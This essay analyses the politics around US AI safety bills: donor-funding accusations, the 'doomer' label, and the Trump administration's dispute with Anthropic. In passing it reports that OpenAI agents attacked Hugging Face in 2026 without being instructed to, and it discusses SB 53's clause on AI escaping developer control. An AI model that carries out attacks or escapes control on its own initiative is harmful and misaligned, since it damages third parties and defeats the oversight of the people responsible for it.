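Calvin responded at the time that people could support the bill without sharing the beliefs attributed to its sponsors. He told KQED that they did not have to find "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible, because AI could also help hackers bring down critical infrastructure.

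### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Encode and Economic Security California Action returned as sponsors of SB 53, but the CAIS Action Fund did not. The Secure AI Project, a new group with ties to effective altruism, joined them. One of its founders, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Open Philanthropy before running FTX's charitable fund, and another, Thomas Woodside, had worked at CAIS.

The claim that the donors wrote the bill is weaker for SB 53, however, because one of the three academics who led the report behind SB 53 was Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047.

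In New York only legislators sponsor bills, so there is no official list of outside sponsors. Encode campaigned for the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed, before Hochul negotiated changes, shared SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, so some of the work of the California bill's sponsors may have reached New York through that bill's text. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at the data company Palantir, which weakens the idea that grant-funded lobbyists had to teach legislators what to think about AI. The AI safety donors who took an interest in his race for Congress did so after the legislature had passed his bill.

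The donors are therefore less directly linked to the text of these two laws than to the text of SB 1047, but opponents have made much the same charge against all three bills.

### Legislators and their staff

The best evidence that donor money reached lawmakers comes from Washington. Horizon placed fellows with Senator Richard Blumenthal and with three of the senators leading work on AI legislation in 2023, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. In 2025, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

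A federal law from 1970 allows nonprofits to pay fellows' salaries. Tim Stretton, who worked on congressional oversight at a watchdog group, told Bordelon that fellows should still avoid subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. He called Horizon's program "a conflict of interest" because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

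Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program had no policy goals of its own, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. But Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the program would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy also welcomed ideological diversity and said it did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

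The senators' offices said that the senators made their own decisions. Offices routinely say this, but some details support it. Young's fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal had been pressing for tougher rules on technology companies for years. Other organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, fund similar fellowships, and Zwetsloot said that Congress needs them because it has so few technical experts.

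A donor who pays an aide's salary can gain influence over which questions a senator's office asks and which experts it calls. This is a reasonable concern, and disclosure is a reasonable remedy, but such influence falls far short of controlling the senator.

In California the argument rests on housing grants. Ball pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given around $5 million to the YIMBY movement, which wants cities to allow more homes. Of this, $500,000 had gone to California YIMBY by the time the group sponsored a housing bill by Wiener that became law in 2021. Ball took this as a sign of a long relationship. But by his own account Wiener had championed the cause since at least 2018, and the grants went to a housing group, not to him. A donor and a politician who agree about housing may well talk to each other, and that could have made Wiener more willing to listen about AI, but it would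 not explain why the state senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1.

### What the $1 billion counts

Sacks popularized a $1 billion figure with his post about "propaganda money". Roytburg summarized his claim as a $1 billion plot to turn Americans against AI. The figure appears to come from Weiss-Blatt, who built it up in stages.

Her first total, published in Techdirt around the start of 2024, was half a billion dollars since 2014. She compiled it from the websites of effective-altruist organizations and two public lists of donations. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, with smaller amounts from two other grant-making funds and from FTX's Future Fund. She left out grants for what she called near-term concerns, such as privacy, fairness and the labor market.

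A later count reached $883 million. Weiss-Blatt then explained in an undated post on X that neither that total nor the earlier one had included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it brought the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, which she rounded to "over $1 Billion".

The addition mixes two kinds of money. The earlier totals are grants that donors had made to other organizations. The $665 million is the value of cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the Ethereum network, gave the institute in 2021, and the institute did not spend it all at once. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Weiss-Blatt's statement in Techdirt that Musk had provided nearly 90% of the institute's funds, which could only be true of accounts that leave out Buterin's gift.

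The total also covers about a decade, and most of it was spent late in that period. People in the effective altruism movement estimated that annual spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019.

Weiss-Blatt's total includes more than spending on lobbying and publicity. Roytburg described it as money for efforts "to study or mitigate" existential risk, and the groups on her map include university labs and blogs as well as advocacy organizations. Much of the money pays for technical research. Redwood Research, which investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). To justify calling such research propaganda, Sacks would have to show that it was false or that its purpose was persuasion.

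The amount donors spent on the bills is a much narrower figure than the $1 billion. It consists of the sponsors' lobbying budgets and the share of their general costs that went to this work. An opponent could assemble most of it, because California requires organizations that lobby to report what they spend.

Pirate Wires has since reported that six grant-makers aligned with effective altruism distributed $1.25 billion in 2025 alone. These grant-makers also fund malaria nets, vaccines and animal welfare, and the figure does not separate out AI. Readers who compare it with the earlier figure could easily conclude that AI safety spending had grown from $1 billion in a decade to more than $1 billion in one year.

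Donors have become more involved in politics. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) covered their spending on that year's elections, and Stan expected much more money for AI safety once the leading AI companies sold shares to the public. People who make the charge in future may therefore have better evidence of political spending than Sacks did. But SB 1047 predates most of that spending, so the evidence would not show that donors were behind the bill.

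Open Philanthropy's reply to Sacks focused more on its purpose than on the amount of money involved. A spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that the organization supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them.

### The link to Sam Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried is useful to opponents because a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. From the New World named him first among the billionaires who had backed the movement behind SB 1047. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal political foundation, listed him among the donors who had shaped the debate on existential risk, and called SB 1047 perhaps the best example of their effect on political decisions. Strom (2026) applied the charge to Anthropic in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, which presented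 the company as Bankman-Fried's heir.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, did fund AI safety work. FTX's Future Fund started making grants in early 2022, and FTX's bankruptcy lawyers later told a court that the exchange had paid the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) $6.5 million between May and September 2022. That was more than the center's first large grant from Open Philanthropy, which followed a few months later. FTX also bought a large stake in Anthropic, and its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024.

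FTX collapsed in November 2022 and police arrested Bankman-Fried the next month, more than a year before Wiener introduced SB 1047. He had no money to spend on the bill and no way to supervise anyone who worked on it. Critics can fairly say at most that Bankman-Fried's money helped build one of the bill's sponsors, and that a former head of his charitable fund helped found a sponsor of SB 53.

Even that is a fact about how the groups got started. Bankman-Fried's customers had a strong claim to recover their money from anyone who received it, and it is reasonable to ask what CAIS did about the $6.5 million, but the answer would have no bearing on whether AI developers should test their models for dangerous abilities.

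### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit against it to ask some of its critics who funded them. Musk was suing over the company's plan to become a more conventional business, and Encode had filed a brief supporting him. In August a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Calvin, who had by then left the CAIS Action Fund and become Encode's general counsel.

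Calvin described the subpoena on X in October, less than two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI had asked about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk. It had also asked for Encode's communications about SB 53, a bill Encode was sponsoring that had no obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the case to intimidate critics while the state was deciding on the bill.

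At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, including the Future of Life Institute and The Midas Project, a small watchdog group. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of the journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the requests, saying that Encode had chosen to involve itself in the lawsuit and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding organizations that took Musk's side. He was right that a court might care about any funding from Musk, because a supposedly independent brief is less credible if a party to the case has paid for it. That reason does not justify asking about conversations with legislators about SB 53. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

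Little evidence of secret funders emerged. Calvin said that Encode had no communications with Musk of the kind OpenAI was looking for, and Johnston said that Musk had not funded The Midas Project. The nearest link was that Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants in 2015, and the institute later gave money to Encode. That link is too indirect to suggest that Musk was behind SB 53.

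OpenAI's suspicion also fits badly with the usual charge about donors. Sacks and Ball pointed to Moskovitz and his allies, whereas OpenAI suspected Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor. Both accusations rest on the assumption that someone rich must be behind Encode's position.

### Was public concern manufactured?

Weiss-Blatt called the network of AI safety groups an "inflated ecosystem" and said it was "a top down one", not a grassroots movement. Campos and Schiff, who study the field, partly agree, though Campos founded an AI safety nonprofit himself. Their paper *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes the field as close to its major donors and contrasts its elite leadership with mass movements such as the climate movement.

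Their history also shows that the ideas came before most of the money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit founded in 2000 to speed up advanced AI, turned to its dangers in 2005, a decade before Open Philanthropy became a major funder. Campos and Schiff name Peter Thiel as the institute's lead donor when its founder introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI lab. Thiel co-founded PayPal, where Sacks was an early executive, and few people would call him an effective altruist.

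Some of the later money went into persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on safety groups that paid online video creators. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacked the Tarbell Center, which gives grants to journalists who cover AI, and calculated that it paid an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supported. These payments show that donors tried to increase coverage of AI's dangers, but not that they changed public opinion or that the coverage was wrong.

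Sacks's own evidence was a survey in which 83% of people in China thought AI did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. He attributed the difference to the donors. But the same survey found 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, where the donors had spent far less. Whatever makes people in those countries wary of AI could also make Americans wary.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a different reply, telling Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. That was a good answer in 2025 but is less complete now. Forlini cited a September 2026 *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Public concern had moved closer to the donors', and opponents could now say that the campaign had worked.

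They would have to separate its effect from those of the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's warning when he resigned from Anthropic, both in the months before the poll. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) argued that the resignation was itself part of the campaign. Goertzel, who runs an AI company, wrote that Coxon had belonged to the movement before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic and was backed by a network experienced in handling the media. He also accepted that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

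If Goertzel is right, people who knew how to get attention helped Coxon do so, and the press should have mentioned his background. That help could explain how many people heard the warning, but not the attack on Hugging Face, which no donor had arranged.

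## The "doomer" label

The claim that a bill's supporters are "doomers" is harder to check than claims about the donors behind it. Tax filings and grant databases can confirm or refute many of the claims about donors, but "doomer" can refer to a forecast about AI, a gloomy mood or a wish to halt the technology, and speakers rarely say which they mean.

### From peak oil to AI

By 2008, people on internet forums were using "doomer" for members who expected oil to run short and industrial civilization to collapse. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew a cartoon doomer, a depressed man in his twenties with a beanie and a cigarette. MEL Magazine described a mocking video in which the character magically becomes a cheerful "bloomer". After Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* in 2019 that people could no longer avert a climate catastrophe, commentators applied the word to those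 who had given up trying to prevent one.

In these older uses, a doomer usually thinks that disaster is coming and little can stop it. The label is an odd one for someone who lobbies for a bill, because lobbying only makes sense if the disaster is avoidable.

The word "doomer" spread into arguments about AI around 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. People who worried about AI already joked about their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Their opponents also called them "decels", short for decelerationists, a label hardly anyone uses for themselves. Many on the other side chose to call themselves "accelerationists", a term from philosophy for people who wanted to speed up capitalism and technology. In 2022 a group of mostly pseudonymous posters founded "effective accelerationism", a play on effective altruism, and Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan both added its abbreviation,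 "e/acc", to their profiles on X.

A few people call themselves doomers, including Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who thinks AI may well kill everyone and who hosts a show called *Doom Debates*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects the label. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025, explaining that his father had died of an illness that became much more treatable a few years later. Yet in a January 2026 essay, Amodei urged readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant believing that doom is inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

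### Four positions under one word

Some people think that building AI smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that if anyone built such an AI under present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He and Nate Soares later published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky wants an international agreement to stop the development of such AI, which goes far beyond a law like SB 53.

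Others think extinction is unlikely, but still likely enough to justify precautions. In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%, which implies that he expects people to survive.

Many researchers give a lower figure that is still well above zero. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, so the true median could be lower. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in 2026 that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. A researcher could hold both views, because a 5% chance at some point in the future is not an imminent danger.

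A third group wants rules against severe but limited harms, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. The bills' sponsors have mostly argued from this position. When Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, he talked about the benefits AI could bring to medicine, climate science and wildfire forecasting, and about the harm social media had done while legislators waited. He called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Alex Bores has presented the RAISE Act as a way to hold companies to safety promises they had already made.

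Finally, some people want rules for harms that AI is already causing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, addressed both existing harms and the worry about severe harm in a 2026 bill, which the White House opposed. The bill called on the largest developers to publish one plan for public safety and another for protecting children.

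One person can hold several of these views, but they differ in what would change that person's mind. Better evidence that humans can control advanced AI should reassure Yudkowsky and Hinton, but it would not reassure a parent worried about what a chatbot is telling a child today.

Advocates have added to the confusion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" loosely. It cites an article by Yoshua Bengio, a supporter of SB 1047, that seems to treat the three words as synonyms. When a supporter calls for rules on "catastrophic risk", readers could easily think this means extinction.

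The same paper examines the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics say such talk attracts investment to AI and lets technology executives dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that it had caused the investment boom, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but readers can check the reasoning. A legislature can also pass rules on both extinction risk and present harms, as Fiefia proposed to do in one bill.

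### What the bills count as harm

SB 1047 and SB 53 both define the harms they are meant to prevent, and neither definition mentions extinction.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or, except for the weapons below, at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
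| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties | Expert-level help with making or releasing such weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for | Attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
| Other conduct | Acts under limited human oversight that would be serious crimes if a person committed them, and other harms of comparable severity | Acts without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them; escape from the control of the developer or user |

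The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which did not involve AI, caused about $10 billion in damage, ten times the financial threshold in SB 53. A legislator can want to prevent another attack like it without holding any theory about superintelligence.

An opponent could point to the last row of the table, since Yudkowsky fears an AI system that escapes human control. The clause in SB 53 does show the influence of people who share that fear. But it covers an escape only if the escape could contribute to harm on the scale in the first row. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also showed that AI agents can carry out a cyberattack without being told to.

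### How the word persuades

A critic who thinks an estimate like Hinton's is too high can give reasons. The word "doomer" instead describes a type of person, whom many listeners already picture as the sad young man in the cartoon, so a critic who uses it can avoid rebutting the estimate. Andreessen similarly called believers in AI risk irrational, but he went on to argue with them, whereas a campaign mailer that uses "doomer" has little room for an argument.

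The label also associates moderate supporters with the views of the most extreme ones. In a *New York Post* column quoted by the newsletter NonZero, Lydia Moynihan defined "AI doomerism" as the belief that advanced AI poses an existential threat to humanity, and said this belief had united socialists, Hollywood unions, January 6 organizers and Chinese officials. Hollywood unions have mostly worried about jobs and about studios copying actors' voices and faces. A union member with those concerns is not a doomer by Moynihan's definition, but the column would lead a reader to think so.

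To a listener who believes that a bill's supporters want to stop AI, even a duty to publish a safety plan can look like the first step to a ban. That a ban will follow is a prediction, and the record so far is mixed. In California the stricter bill came first, and the milder one, SB 53, became law. In Congress the proposals have become stronger, and the SAFE AI Act would let a federal body limit how fast a developer's models improve. Its sponsors wrote it after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so those events may explain the change better than a plan by SB 53's supporters would. An opponent could make the worry about later steps more precise by pointing to a clause that lets regulators tighten the rules without a new vote.

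Supporters of the bills use labels in the same way. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) borrowed the term "deniers" from the climate debate, which implies that the other side is refusing to look at settled facts. Some people who oppose AI safety bills deny the risk, but others accept it and think a particular bill would not reduce it.

### The best case for using it

Some advocates openly say they want to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The group PauseAI is named for that goal. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute organized a call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its October 2025 statement went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute has also funded Encode, a sponsor of both SB 1047 and SB 53.

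A legislator who meets a lobbyist from a group with such funding can fairly ask whether the group wants anything beyond the bill. The answer might affect how the legislator votes on the group's next bill. It can also help the legislator judge how a vague clause might be applied, since people who want to halt AI development may press regulators to interpret it as strictly as possible.

The label "doomer" is a poor guide to who supports which policy. It obscures both how dangerous a person thinks AI is and which policy they favor, and one doesn't determine the other. Hinton, who thinks humanity will probably survive, signed the statement against superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill to pause the construction of AI data centers until Congress enacts safeguards, but Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that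 this kind of politics was not working out as traditional AI safety advocates had hoped.

"Pause advocate" would be a more accurate label for people who want a halt. Anyone can check whether it fits by reading what the person has signed.

### Claims about violence and extremism

Some opponents use "doomer" to suggest that supporters of AI safety are dangerous. In November 2025 a cofounder of Stop AI, a Bay Area protest group, abandoned the group's commitment to nonviolence and assaulted another member, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. The group feared he might get a weapon, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

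The following spring, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Industry figures, including OpenAI's Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers".

RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) made a more careful version of this argument. It accepted that there are legitimate questions about AI safety, but warned that unstable people may hear apocalyptic language as a call to violence. That is a good reason for advocates to speak carefully, but not a reason to reject a bill, because the duty to report safety incidents would be just as useful or useless if nobody had attacked Altman's home.

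Dossier went further and argued that violence follows from the movement's ethics. On its account, many advocates are utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, and a utilitarian who believes that AI may kill everyone will eventually conclude that extreme acts are justified. It conceded that prominent advocates had condemned the violence. But a utilitarian also has to consider whether an attack would work, and burning one executive's house would not stop AI development and would discredit the people trying to regulate it. The same argument could be made against opponents of regulation. Andreessen wrote in his 2023 manifesto that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder", but no sensible person treats that as a threat against legislators.

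Yudkowsky's *Time* essay gives opponents a stronger argument. It said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Yudkowsky was describing how states might enforce a treaty, not encouraging individuals to attack anyone. The proposal is still extreme, and readers may reasonably hold it against him, but Wiener, Bores and Fiefia have proposed nothing like it.

Other people blame the industry's own language. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) cites experts who thought that describing AI as both disruptive and inevitable could make people desperate. Both explanations are plausible, but two cases are too few to show which kind of talk matters more, or whether either man would have been peaceful without it.

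Build American AI, an advocacy group, has instead tied critics to China. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described the group as an offshoot of Leading the Future. In spring 2026, Sanders hosted an online discussion about AI's existential threat with two American safety advocates and two Chinese experts. Nathan Leamer, the group's executive director, wrote that Sanders had let members of "CCP-controlled organizations" join his "anti innovation party", and shared a post that accused a senator of endorsing "America's surrender to China". The Chinese experts' employers are relevant to a discussion of cooperation with China, but they do not show that Sanders wanted to surrender. NonZero compared the tactic to McCarthyism but granted that Leamer had not tried to get anyone fired.

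In another case, Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project reported that Build American AI had paid a contractor that used AI "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Internal records from the site, Acutus, mention an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. PauseAI suggested that the effort appeared to trace back to OpenAI, but Build American AI's payment to a contractor does not establish that.

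An X account called "John Doomer" (@JonathanDoomer) posted as though it belonged to an opponent of AI. Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected both it and an account that mocked doomers, called "Doomers are dumb", to Build American AI. In a passage quoted in Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, they wrote that a John Doomer post two weeks before the attack on Altman showed an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911".

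If the industry's allies ran the account, they were producing the rhetoric that they blamed on their opponents, but a connection to the account does not prove that they ran it. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* presents the connection as funding, although its text also describes the accounts more cautiously as "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. Showing that Leading the Future paid for calls to violence would require a payment record or evidence that it had approved the posts. Until then, the account is also poor evidence of what real AI safety advocates believe.

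### After company heads voiced the same fears

The label became harder to use in September 2026. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk then backed efforts to find ways to control the pace of development. Calling someone a doomer had suggested that they did not understand the technology or wanted it to fail, and neither was plausible of three men who run AI companies.

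Opponents began using the word "doomer" more often. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". All nine surged right after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or political groups backed by the industry, though some commentators with no known ties joined in.

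Johnston chose the accounts because they were spreading these attacks, so his figures cannot show how many of the industry's defenders have such ties. The subject was also widely covered in the news, so unpaid critics would have posted more too. Johnston, whose own group had received a subpoena from OpenAI, accepted that AI safety groups are well funded and also deserve skepticism.

The accusation behind "doomer" also changed. David Sacks had used "Doomer Industrial Complex" to describe a network of donors, but President Trump was now calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. In *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, Dragu (2026) asked whether experts' warnings that AI could wipe out humanity were an excuse for global control.

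Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) quotes Republican senators suggesting commercial motives. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, companies often asked him for regulation because they did not want competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the insiders were creating demand for security products they would later sell. Scott also said that people with families should not build something that would kill them, which is a fair challenge to the companies but would be a strange reason to leave them unregulated.

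Ted Cruz called the warnings "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to protect them from new competitors. That same month he was negotiating with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block the release of dangerous models.

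## The Trump administration's charges against Anthropic

David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit it, a month before he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning Americans against AI. Officials and allies of President Trump repeated versions of this charge for more than a year. In that time, Anthropic came to support much stricter rules, and several of its rivals came to agree with it.

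### The exchange of October 2025

On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds that they are clothes on a chair. With AI, he wrote, people would turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He was optimistic about how far the technology would go but also "deeply afraid". He wrote that developers could not reliably give AI systems the goals they intended, and that the systems had begun to help build their successors.

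Clark asked for policies that were mild by comparison. He wanted the public to make AI companies release data on jobs, on their users' mental health and on systems that pursue the wrong goals, but he didn't name a bill. He also wrote that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit fear. Clark questioned his opponents' motives too, complaining that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was just a tool.

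Sacks, a venture capitalist then working in the White House, responded on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). This frustration had been building for months, according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had voiced a similar suspicion when he suggested that Dario Amodei thought only Anthropic should build advanced AI. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie", according to Lichtenberg (2025) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*.

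Clark replied to Sacks on X that working with startups had shaped Anthropic's views on regulation, including its preference for a federal standard, and offered to work with him on one. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, then brought effective altruism into the argument. He accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

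LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He disclosed that Greylock, the venture firm where he is a partner, had invested in Anthropic, so his praise is weak evidence of the company's motives. Sacks responded by accusing Hoffman of being a leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, a charge unrelated to AI. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks's reply in one word.

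Amodei responded on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), without naming Sacks. He wrote that Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but had supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He added that harming startups made no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He also listed the company's links with the administration, including a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. 404 Media thought he was trying to calm investors who had seen a White House official attack the company.

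Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved the company's Claude app for government use, and said Anthropic had chosen to portray itself "as a foe of the Trump administration".

He claimed that Anthropic had caused the wave of state bills, that its warnings were insincere or exaggerated, and that the bills would benefit it. The first two claims are about Anthropic's own conduct, but whether the third is true depends on what the bills require and who would have to comply.

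### Did Anthropic cause the state bills?

If Anthropic had started the wave of bills, it should have been involved before legislators introduced them. Its public positions mostly came later.

| Measure | Introduced | What Anthropic did in public |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | February 2024 | Asked for amendments in July 2024; told Newsom in August that the benefits likely outweighed the costs |
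| SB 53 (California) | January 2025 | Published its own transparency proposal in July 2025; endorsed the bill in September |
| RAISE Act (New York) | March 2025 | Took no official position in June 2025, while Clark criticized the bill; welcomed the signed law in December |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (Congress) | May 2025 | Opposed it in June 2025 |

Anthropic's main effect on SB 1047, which it did not start, was to weaken the bill. Amodei described his part in a December 2026 post on X, which a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), reproduces in full. He wrote that he had believed the original bill would never become law, because every large AI company detested it and the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them became neutral. He spent weeks rereading the bill and asking companies about their concerns, then drafted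 several alternative structures for it and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. He also tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but they still thought the amended bill was too strict. After Anthropic sent its cautious letter of support, he called Newsom to repeat the company's position.

Sacks's claim is stronger for SB 53. Wiener's first version mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. He added the disclosure duties in July 2025, after the governor's academic advisers had reported and two days after Anthropic published its proposal for similar duties. The proposal was published too late to have prompted the change, but Anthropic had also worked in private. According to 凤凰网, Amodei wrote that an earlier, stronger draft by the company became one of the sources for the bill. In his October 2025 statement, he said Anthropic had also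 proposed an early version of the exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic therefore helped shape SB 53, although Wiener was working on such laws before the company took an interest in them.

The claim that Anthropic is trying to burden startups fails for the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it. Clark complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. In January 2026, after Hochul had negotiated a version closer to SB 53, Amodei cited both laws as early models for others, according to Quartz. He also warned that careless overreach would lead to a backlash and "safety theater".

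Anthropic also opposed the moratorium on state laws. Its opposition helped protect the state bills, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, and most of those 99 senators were surely not following Anthropic. In June 2026 the company told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026).

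Anthropic was also far from "principally responsible" for the whole "state regulatory frenzy". It was deeply involved in a few prominent bills about catastrophic risk, but state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, including many on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring software. Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, before Anthropic had taken a public position on SB 1047.

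Anthropic's role in state AI legislation grew after Sacks made the accusation. In May 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring outside safety audits of AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed it, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). Amodei later claimed that Anthropic had played a key role in passing it, and said the company had promoted bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. The Massachusetts bill would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. It put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

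Sacks's claim about causation was therefore more accurate by late 2026 than when he made it. But Amodei probably overstated Anthropic's part. He was answering a supporter of AI safety who had accused the company of not fighting hard enough for strong laws, so he had a reason to emphasize its efforts.

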